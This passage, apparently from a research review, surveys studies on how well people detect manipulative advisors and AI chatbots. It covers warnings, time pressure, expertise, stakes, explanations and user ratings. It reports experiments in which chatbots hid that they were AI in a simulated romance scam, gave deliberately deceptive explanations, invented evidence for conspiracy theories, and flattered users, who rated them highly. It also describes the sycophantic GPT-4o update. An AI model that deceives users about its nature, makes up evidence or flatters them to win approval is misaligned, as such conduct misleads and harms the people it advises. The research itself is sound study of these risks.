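The explanation comes after the fact, though, and the four projects differ in so many ways that other explanations could also fit. For example, warnings might affect the writers' opinions on the death penalty less than they affect a choice of hotel. Researchers could test the explanation by having people write down their own view before the assistant makes any suggestions. If the explanation is right, a warning should then start to work. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

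### Training people in advance

Psychologists have long tried to prepare people for manipulation by showing them weakened examples of it, a method called inoculation or prebunking. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation, and afterwards they rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable.

Players may have become better at telling misleading tweets from honest ones, or merely more suspicious of all tweets. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrustful in general.

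Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies with 7,286 people in which training helped participants identify emotional manipulation. The training helped them tell true content from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. A frightening message can be true, so a person who has learned to spot appeals to fear still has to check whether the message is accurate.

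Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts, whereas advice from a chatbot mixes steering with real help. The AI Watchdog experiment, which gave some people a briefing to read, is among the few to test training in conversations with a chatbot. People who had read a briefing flagged about 10% of steered messages, compared with 3.7% for those without help. They also followed about 60% of steered suggestions, compared with 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

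It is also unclear whether live warnings teach people to tell good advice from bad. Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a tool that made people reject all advice would have scored just as well. In the tissue experiments, by contrast, the first warning made people less likely to copy the AI system's wrong labels without changing their accuracy on the images it had labelled correctly. But they could see the right answer for themselves, which people who need advice usually can't.

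### When the warning tool is wrong

A tool that warns about manipulation is itself an advisor, and people may trust it more than it deserves. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants each claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was honest, saw an AI system's guess and could then switch to it.

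The researchers chose which of GPT-4's guesses to show people, so the model's own ability hardly matters here. They created advisors that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best advisor improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew its success rate. The worst one made them less accurate than they had been on their own, unless the researchers disclosed its success rate. People had expected the AI to be better than it was, and without the disclosure they kept relying on it.

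Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in which people could consult a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67% of the time. Only a minority used it, but those who did almost always accepted its result.

AI Watchdog was much better than these lie detectors at its own task. In the group that could dismiss warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten steered messages and gave 4.1 false alarms over the other 18:

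hit rate = (10 − 1.3) ÷ 10 = 87%

false alarm rate = 4.1 ÷ 18 = 23%

The warning software had a d′ of about 1.9. In the experiment, more than a third of all messages contained scripted steering, so about two thirds of the warnings were correct. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, the same software would give about 9 correct warnings and 224 false ones in every 1,000 messages, so about one warning in 27 would be correct. Research on computer security suggests that users stop paying attention to warnings they see too often.

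Subtler manipulation would also be harder for software to catch. AI Watchdog only had to detect manipulation that the researchers had scripted to fit its five definitions. Smith and colleagues tried to identify their chatbot's tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with them hardly better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. They gave up on using a classifier and relied instead on the chatbot's private plans, which a company with a manipulative chatbot would have no reason to share.

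## How do time pressure, expertise, stakes and familiarity change detection?

Most people in the experiments so far had a few unhurried minutes with an advisor they had never met, and they had little to lose. A real client may be in a hurry, know the subject well, have her savings at stake or have relied on the same advisor for years. Any of these could change how well she tells manipulative from honest advice (her sensitivity), how readily she suspects anyone (her response bias), or only how often she follows the advice (her compliance).

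Few experiments have varied these conditions with a manipulative advisor. Researchers have mostly used lies, phishing emails or AI systems that make unintended mistakes. A faulty AI system's mistakes aren't chosen to escape notice, while a manipulative advisor can pick the falsehoods or omissions that the client is least likely to catch. Copying a wrong answer also doesn't show that someone failed to detect a problem, because they may have doubted the answer but had no better one.

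### Time pressure and workload

In two experiments, people were worse at telling genuine emails from phishing emails, which pose as genuine to obtain passwords or money, when they had less time (Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2023, *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*). Each experiment had 191 participants, who sorted a mixture of the two kinds under high or low time pressure. Their response bias, meaning their general tendency to label emails as phishing or as genuine, varied with the number of suspicious features in each email.

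Some participants were particularly good at using such features. In the first experiment, nobody knew that the study was about phishing. The skilled participants were better than others at telling phishing from legitimate email, but they were also more inclined to call an email phishing. In the second, the researchers told everyone beforehand how common phishing would be. The skilled participants still did better, and they had no more false alarms than the others.

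Workload may have a similar effect. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment by Vishwanath and colleagues in which people with a high volume of email were significantly more likely to respond to phishing. But responding shows compliance rather than a failure of detection, so busy people may have noticed less or may have answered more email of every kind.

Some manipulators create the time pressure themselves, which gives the target something to notice. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails that language models had tailored to their targets, participants disagreed about whether urgency was a good or bad sign. Of the comments that took a side, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% negative. One participant asked, "Why must this be urgent?" A deadline set by the target's own job gives no such hint about the advisor.

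The effect of a deadline on people who get AI advice depends on when the advice appears. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for sick aliens using lists of symptoms and rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without on-screen countdowns. The table shows how often their answers matched the AI system's when it recommended a wrong or second-best medicine.

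| When the AI recommendation appeared | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% | 59% |
| After the person gave a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| A mixture of before, after and never | 50% | 44% |

The researchers report a significant increase only when the advice came first. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the recommendation, even in a hurry.

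Relying on the AI system in a hurry was reasonable. When the advice came first, people under time pressure took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, because the advice was usually good. The same habit would do more harm with an advisor who was honest about most things but manipulative about the decision that mattered.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. When advice came first, matching rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. The comparison may have hidden part of the effect, because people who had worked under the countdown kept hurrying after it disappeared.

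Experts also rely slightly more on AI advice when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with AI estimates, about half of which were highly accurate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

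The countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often. In 19 of 280 judgments (7%) with the countdown, and the same number without it, an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a threshold used in genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side in agreement with the AI system. In 29 other cases, the AI system helped experts correct a mistake. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with 19 cases in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Some reversals may not have been due to the AI system, since people's estimates can vary over two weeks.

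Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats this as well established. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed and cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Similarly, in an experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI system's.

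These results may differ because a deadline can cut short different parts of a decision. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a review of research relevant to emergency medicine, people rely more on AI advice when they have had little time to look at the problem before receiving it, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time to evaluate it afterwards. But people also need time to take in advice and change their minds, so a very short deadline could leave them with their first answer.

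### Professional lie-catchers

Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis found that people who judge honesty for a living, such as police officers, were about as accurate as students and other amateurs. Street noted that police officers tend to call more statements lies, so their work seems to affect their response bias more than their sensitivity.

The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan tested about 20,000 people and claimed to have found 50 "truth wizards" who could spot deception at least 80% of the time. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal objected in 2007 that these people might just have been lucky.

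A simple calculation shows why luck is a serious concern. Suppose 20,000 people each judge 20 statements by tossing a coin. The chance that any one of them gets at least 16 right is 0.59%, so the expected number of "wizards" is:

20,000 × 0.59% = 118

This shows that when so many people are tested, high scores mean little until the same people repeat them on new tests. It doesn't prove that Ekman and O'Sullivan's wizards were lucky, because Ekman and O'Sullivan used different tests. O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had criticised an account of the early stages of ongoing research. Another psychologist, Gary Bond, later tested 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students under stricter conditions and found two exceptionally accurate people, both officers.

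Even if all 50 wizards were real, that would be one person in 400. They also showed their skill by watching faces and listening to voices, and a text chatbot has no face or voice.

### Knowledge of the subject

A client who knows the subject can check the advice against that knowledge. Some sellers apparently expect this to matter, since Athens taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. In the tumour study, experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI estimates, as did those who had felt more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar 2005 finding by Dreiseitl and Binder that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis after a decision-support system disagreed.

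But Rosbach and colleagues measured how far experts moved towards the AI estimate whether it was right or wrong, so their result shows only that experienced pathologists followed the AI less, not whether they are better at telling good AI advice from bad. The sample also had few beginners, as only two of the 28 participants had worked in the field for less than five years.

Experienced professionals can also be misled by wrong advice. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong judgment by 26%.

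None of these systems was designed to mislead anyone. A pathologist can count the cells in the image, but an experienced investor who hears a slanted account of a fund can't directly see what the broker left out. Her knowledge would help if she could use it to work out what to ask for.

### Knowledge of AI

Many proposals for protecting people from manipulative AI rely on AI literacy, meaning an understanding of how AI systems work and fail. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), an early test of this idea, found no clear benefit. The researchers ran a quiz game at two events, one attended mainly by high-school students and the other a scientific conference on machine learning. Players chose among four answers and could ask for a hint written by Llama 2, an older language model. Some hints argued for a wrong answer with invented reasons,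 and players knew that hints could mislead them.

Players followed 459 of the 1,373 deceptive hints, or 33%. Conference attendees did not differ significantly from the students, and age, gender and education made no significant difference. When players had already chosen the right answer and then received a hint supporting a different answer, they switched to a wrong one about 17% of the time.

The researchers counted a player as having detected manipulation whenever she chose an answer other than the one the hint suggested, so the game measured compliance with the hint. This method would count a player who already knew a country's capital as a detector, but would miss one who distrusted the hint and followed it for lack of a better idea. The researchers also recorded only 48 plays at the conference, compared with 266 at the other event, so they could have missed a moderate benefit of expertise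 in AI.

The paper recommends AI literacy as the main long-term protection, although its results give little support for this. Users who understand how a language model works know that it can produce convincing falsehoods, but they can't tell from that whether a particular answer is false.

### High stakes for the liar

Ekman and others expect high-stakes lies to be easier to catch, because someone who risks prison or a fortune feels fear and guilt, which show in the face and voice. Bond and DePaulo's data suggest instead that speakers motivated to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying, since an honest person with a lot at stake is also nervous. High stakes would then make judges more suspicious but not more accurate.

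The final round of the British television show *Golden Balls* provides an unusually good test. Two contestants each secretly choose "split" or "steal", with an average prize of over £13,000. If both split, they share the money. If one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk for about 20 seconds, and nearly all of them indicate that they will split, but 46% steal.

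Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed 615 people clips of these conversations and asked how likely a contestant was to steal. Viewers could earn $5 for an accurate prediction. They were right 53.5% of the time. In 24.7% of all cases they trusted a contestant who stole, and in 21.8% they suspected one who split. With 46% of contestants stealing, this gives:

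hit rate = 1 − (24.7 ÷ 46) = 46%

false alarm rate = 21.8 ÷ 54 = 40%

d′ = z(46%) − z(40%) = −0.10 − (−0.25) = 0.15

That is close to the average judge's 0.2 in laboratory studies, where the lies are usually trivial. The comparison is rough because viewers were predicting what a contestant would choose, and she might sincerely promise to split and then change her mind.

Viewers who were told after each guess what the contestant had really done were no more accurate than the others. Viewers thought they had been right 56.4% of the time, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual accuracy.

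A computer model that used facial expressions, voice, words and background facts did better, with 65.6% of its predictions correct. High-stakes deception therefore leaves some evidence that viewers miss. But two of the model's most useful clues were the contestant's age and the size of the prize, which are not signs of lying. The emotions also didn't fit the idea that fear gives liars away, as contestants whose faces showed more fear were less likely to steal. (The face-reading software could analyse only 56% of the video frames for the average contestant.)

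The wording of a promise was more useful, because contestants who promised explicitly and unconditionally to split were less likely to steal. Turmunkh and colleagues had found in 2019 that contestants who made statements they could later defend as truthful were more likely to steal. Such statements resemble the broker's evasive answer about bad years. A listener can ask for a plain commitment and notice whether she gets one.

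In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested whether the model could help viewers. The 597 participants watched the same 20 clips, and two groups saw flags on four of them showing that an algorithm had rated the contestant very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three out of four flags were correct, though viewers did not know this. For contestants rated very likely to steal, viewers without flags were right 41% of the time. Those who saw the flag before the clip were right 61% of the time, and those who saw it afterwards 47%, which was not a significant improvement.

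Swaroop and colleagues found the same pattern with bad advice in their puzzles. Advice influences people more when they have not yet formed a view, so it helps them more when it is right and harms them more when it is wrong. Forming a view before consulting an advisor protects against manipulation, but it also leads people to ignore some good advice.

### High stakes for the person being advised

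In the game about hidden numbers, receivers did no better when the payoffs were ten times as high, even though people might look harder when they have more to lose. The viewers of *Golden Balls* also had money at stake and did little better than chance, but that study had no unpaid group for comparison.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in X-ray-like images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with recommendations from an AI system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. In the high-stakes group, it was life-threatening, and participants could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

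People in the high-stakes group spent longer on each image with AI advice but were no more accurate. They made more mistakes on the images the AI got wrong. When the AI contradicted a correct first diagnosis, the typical person kept that diagnosis 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Johnson concludes that under high stakes, people deferred to wrong advice more the longer they deliberated. His estimates support a weaker claim. In the low-stakes group, a person who took longer by one standard deviation had about three times the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis. The odds ratio for the high-stakes group is that figure multiplied by the estimated effect of raising the stakes:

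3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99

An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, so extra time was associated with resisting wrong advice when the stakes were low but not when they were higher.

Both groups also rated the diagnosis as extremely important, so it is unclear how strongly the high-stakes group felt the difference. If the effect is real, it may be because anxious people doubt their own judgment and want someone else to share the responsibility. A patient facing surgery may read a doctor's advice closely and still find it harder to refuse than they would if less were at stake.

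### A week of texting

Long acquaintance can make people more trusting, as the research on truth bias between partners suggested. Romance-baiting scammers exploit this. They befriend someone by text over weeks or months, then recommend an investment on a fake trading platform.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested a harmless version of a scam. They told 22 participants, mostly from a university, to expect a week of texting with two people. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI system, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that was told to hide that it was an AI. Software broke the AI's messages into short bursts, added small typing errors and delayed its replies. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install an app.

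Participants trusted the AI partner significantly more than the human one, and 46% installed the AI's app, while 18% installed the human's. They also sent the AI partner at least 70% of their messages. One participant called it "almost addictive".

The difference in compliance is hard to interpret because the AI system recommended a productivity tool, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were also texting as part of their jobs and may have made less effort than a scammer who has a quota to meet. The experiment compares AI partners with human ones, but it cannot show how much a week of friendship adds to compliance because nobody received the request on the first day.

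Some participants became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all stopped suspecting anything. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. When the AI partner forgot a name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. This fits Levine's account of how suspicion lapses.

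Asking directly whether the speaker was an AI system would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three commercial models with the same instructions, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers identified the speaker as an AI system.

After the week, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was artificial, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as obvious once one knows the outcome. But participants learned only that one partner was an AI system, and guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so they must have had useful evidence about which one it was. Before the reveal, they had no reason to compare their partners with that question in mind, which is the difference between prompted and unprompted detection. Even when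 prompted, they were identifying a machine, which is easier than identifying a hidden aim.

A good record can also make people less wary of an advisor. In the quiz game, Wilczyński and colleagues found that players who had seen a higher share of truthful hints were significantly more likely to follow a deceptive one. Trusting an advisor who has usually been right is reasonable, but it lets a manipulative advisor gain trust with honest advice and then exploit it for one profitable recommendation.

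### Conversational tone

A chatbot's conversational style can raise trust within a single reply. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

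Because everyone received false information, the experiment cannot show whether a friendly tone makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to believe both, which would be a change in response bias. Either way, both manipulative and honest advisors would benefit from sounding friendly.

A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust by itself. Some participants could also click a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of them did. Trust fell only among those who clicked. People who were already doubtful may have been more likely to click, so part of the difference may have existed before they checked.

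### Explanations

People often ask an advisor to explain a recommendation so they can judge it for themselves, but an explanation can also make a false claim more believable. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. After each rating, an AI system told them whether the statement was true, with or without a reason, and they could revise their answer. Half of the system's verdicts were deliberately wrong.

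A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason could be that someone who already leans towards the right answer can move only a little further towards it after an honest explanation, but much further away from it after a deceptive one. Because the study measured the size of the change in either direction, deceptive explanations would show a larger effect even if both kinds were equally persuasive.

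People who did better on a test of careful thinking, which measured how well they resisted tempting but wrong answers, were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. But they rated their own knowledge, and real knowledge might have helped.

The logic of an explanation did matter. Explanations that could be true without the headline being true raised belief in false headlines less than logically valid ones did. For example, a news channel's support for a politician does not show that it plans to expand. A client can therefore ask whether a reason, if true, would support the recommendation. This won't catch an advisor who gives relevant but false reasons, or who mentions only the true ones that favor the recommendation.

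The explanations came from GPT-3, a model several generations old, and the researchers kept only its better ones. The study also mislabeled at least one trivia item, classing as deceptive the accurate explanation that aircraft black boxes are bright orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which concern headlines. The researchers measured belief but did not ask participants whether they suspected the AI system of misleading them on purpose.

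### Directions and kinds of evidence

The table's last column shows whether each result comes from manipulation by an advisor, or only from strangers' lies or honest AI mistakes.

| Condition | Direction | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Lower sensitivity to phishing; more reliance on wrong AI advice in some experiments, especially when the advice comes first | Phishing by strangers; AI mistakes |
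| Heavy email load | More responses to phishing | Phishing by strangers |
| Experience in judging honesty | Little or no gain in sensitivity; police more ready to accuse | Lies |
| Experience in the subject | Less reliance on AI advice, right or wrong | AI mistakes |
| Expertise in AI | No significant change in compliance, from a small sample | Deliberately misleading AI hints |
| High stakes for the speaker | Little sign of higher sensitivity; speakers seem more deceptive whether or not they lie | Lies |
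| High stakes for the person advised | More time spent, but more mistakes when the advice was wrong; one small study | AI mistakes |
| More honest advice beforehand | More compliance with deceptive hints | Deliberately misleading AI hints |
| A week of texting | More trust in an AI partner than a human one; effect of the week itself unknown | AI partner with a hidden identity and aim |
| Conversational tone | More belief in false claims; effect on sensitivity unknown | False health claims planted by researchers |
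| Explanations | More belief in false headlines and less in true ones | Deliberately deceptive AI verdicts |

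## Do users' ratings and complaints reveal a manipulative advisor?

A company or regulator can't observe every conversation between an advisor and a client, so it relies largely on clients' complaints and on ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

For a complaint about manipulation to reach someone who can act on it, the advice has to affect the person, she has to notice that something is wrong, she has to blame the advisor rather than herself or bad luck, and she has to bother to report it. Suppose a chatbot tries to steer 10,000 people into a poor investment fund. With invented rates for each step:

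10,000 people × 30% who buy the fund because of the steering = 3,000

3,000 × 15% who notice that something is wrong = 450

450 × 50% who blame the chatbot = 225

225 × 5% who report it = 11

Fewer than one in 250 of the people the chatbot harmed would report it. Each percentage applies only to the people left after the previous step, so doubling the share who notice would still produce only about 22 reports. This calculation leaves out people who recognize the steering, ignore the advice and still report the chatbot.

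### What fraud victims report

Fraud surveys give figures for the last step. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims complained to someone other than family and friends. Most of these complaints went to a business involved in the sale, with 30% of victims complaining to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3% complained to any government body. Including the Better Business Bureaus, private organisations that handle complaints about companies, raises the figure to 4.8%.

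Fraud victims complained most when the harm was obvious. Of those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Fewer than 20% did so after buying a fraudulent computer repair. A likely reason is that a missing parcel is much easier to notice than an unnecessary repair. Slanted advice, like an unnecessary repair, is hard for the person receiving it to recognize.

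More recent surveys show higher rates of reporting to the authorities, but most cases still go unreported. In England and Wales, about one in seven fraud offences reached the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting service, in the year to September 2024, according to an official estimate in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*. In Gallup's (2026) survey of 5,173 American adults in January and February, 79% of victims had told at least one organisation, usually a bank or payment platform, but only 13% of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025*. The surveys define fraud differently, so the differences in their reporting rates don't show that people have become more willing to report it.

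Users would naturally complain about a chatbot to the company that runs it, just as fraud victims mostly turn to the seller. If that company had the chatbot steer users, it has little reason to investigate.

### Ratings of agreeable chatbots

Ratings can catch some cases that complaints miss, because a user can press a thumbs-down button without suspecting manipulation or writing a complaint. But a rating mainly reflects whether the user liked the conversation. Most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment called even the manipulative agents helpful, and research on sycophancy suggests that users can prefer the worse advisor.

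In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people who had answered similar requests for advice. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

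After these live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 9% higher, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. These percentages compare average ratings. The results for the imagined disputes were similar, with larger effects on judgment.

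The live experiment, however, compared two slanted chatbots rather than a flatterer and an honest advisor. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. People may simply have disliked the one that condemned them. Participants described the two as objective or fair about equally often, so many apparently didn't notice the slant, whichever direction it took.

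In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots in random order and choose one to continue with. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Some users could evidently tell the chatbots apart, but many chose for reasons other than objectivity.

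The sycophantic chatbot still appealed to people over longer use. In another experiment, the team divided 1,364 people between the three chatbots and a group without one. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt increasingly well understood. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, which a rating of the chatbot would not have shown. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

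### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' ratings of a chatbot with its accuracy. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the standard version no special instructions. In an automated test, the model answered factual questions and a simulated user then repeatedly objected. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

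People then used the same four versions in two studies. In one, 200 participants discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the standard version. Their ratings of the standard and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, even though the two versions differed greatly in accuracy under pressure.

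Participants never asked the factual questions, so they never saw the strongly sycophantic version give in, and their ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed with them, in which case the ratings measured agreeableness. Its honesty didn't produce better emails either, since the final drafts were of similar quality in every group. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, the researchers could have missed modest differences.

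### Rating a chatbot that misinforms

Flattery is pleasant, so good ratings for it are not very surprising. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. The chatbots that argued for a theory often invented evidence. Fact-checking software classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

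The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it.

| First experiment | Chatbot promoting the theory | Chatbot debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave information the person had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
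| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| From adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| From unbiased (−2) to biased (2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a scale of 1 to 7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Share of claims that the software rated false | 26.5% | 11.8% |

The difference in users' bias ratings could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant and favoured the promoting chatbot, which made more than twice as many false claims as the debunking one. The gap on the collaborative scale was 0.42 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the promoting chatbot would give a higher collaborative rating than a random user of the debunking chatbot about 62% of the time. Someone who assumed that the lower-rated chatbot was the misleading one would therefore be wrong more often than right.

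The equal bias ratings are easier to defend, because both chatbots had instructions to argue for one side. The promoting chatbot also had an advantage, since participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgment. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o and produced much the same pattern of ratings.

After the conversation, the researchers told people that the promoting chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People may have recognised the falsehoods once the second chatbot explained them, or they may just have believed it as readily as they had believed the first.

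### Ratings of real conversations

Users of commercial chatbots also give high ratings to some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used software to look for conversations that could undermine a user's autonomy by distorting her beliefs, value judgments or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude confirmed a user's far-fetched theory. A severe risk of distorted actions appeared in one in 6,000, and typically involved Claude writing a message for the user to send to a partner or relative.

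Few of these conversations were manipulative in the usual sense. According to Anthropic's summary, users mostly asked Claude to tell them what to do or whether they were right, and Claude did. The conversations still show how people rate advice that may be bad for them.

The researchers studied more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so kinder ratings for conversations about users' personal lives do not fully explain it.

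Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's suggestions against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition", and another, "you made me do stupid things". Only the second user clearly blamed Claude. This finding is partly circular, because the software often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret.

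Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave Claude above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A person who still believes what the advisor told her has no reason to give it a thumbs-down, even if the belief has done damage.

Only some users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The researchers also could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who realised a month later that she had sent the wrong message would probably not go back to say so.

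### The GPT-4o update

Training a chatbot on users' approval can make it more sycophantic. OpenAI did this by accident with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

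Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it. Automated evaluations looked good too, but none of those the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

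OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users had also complained that the model was obsequious.

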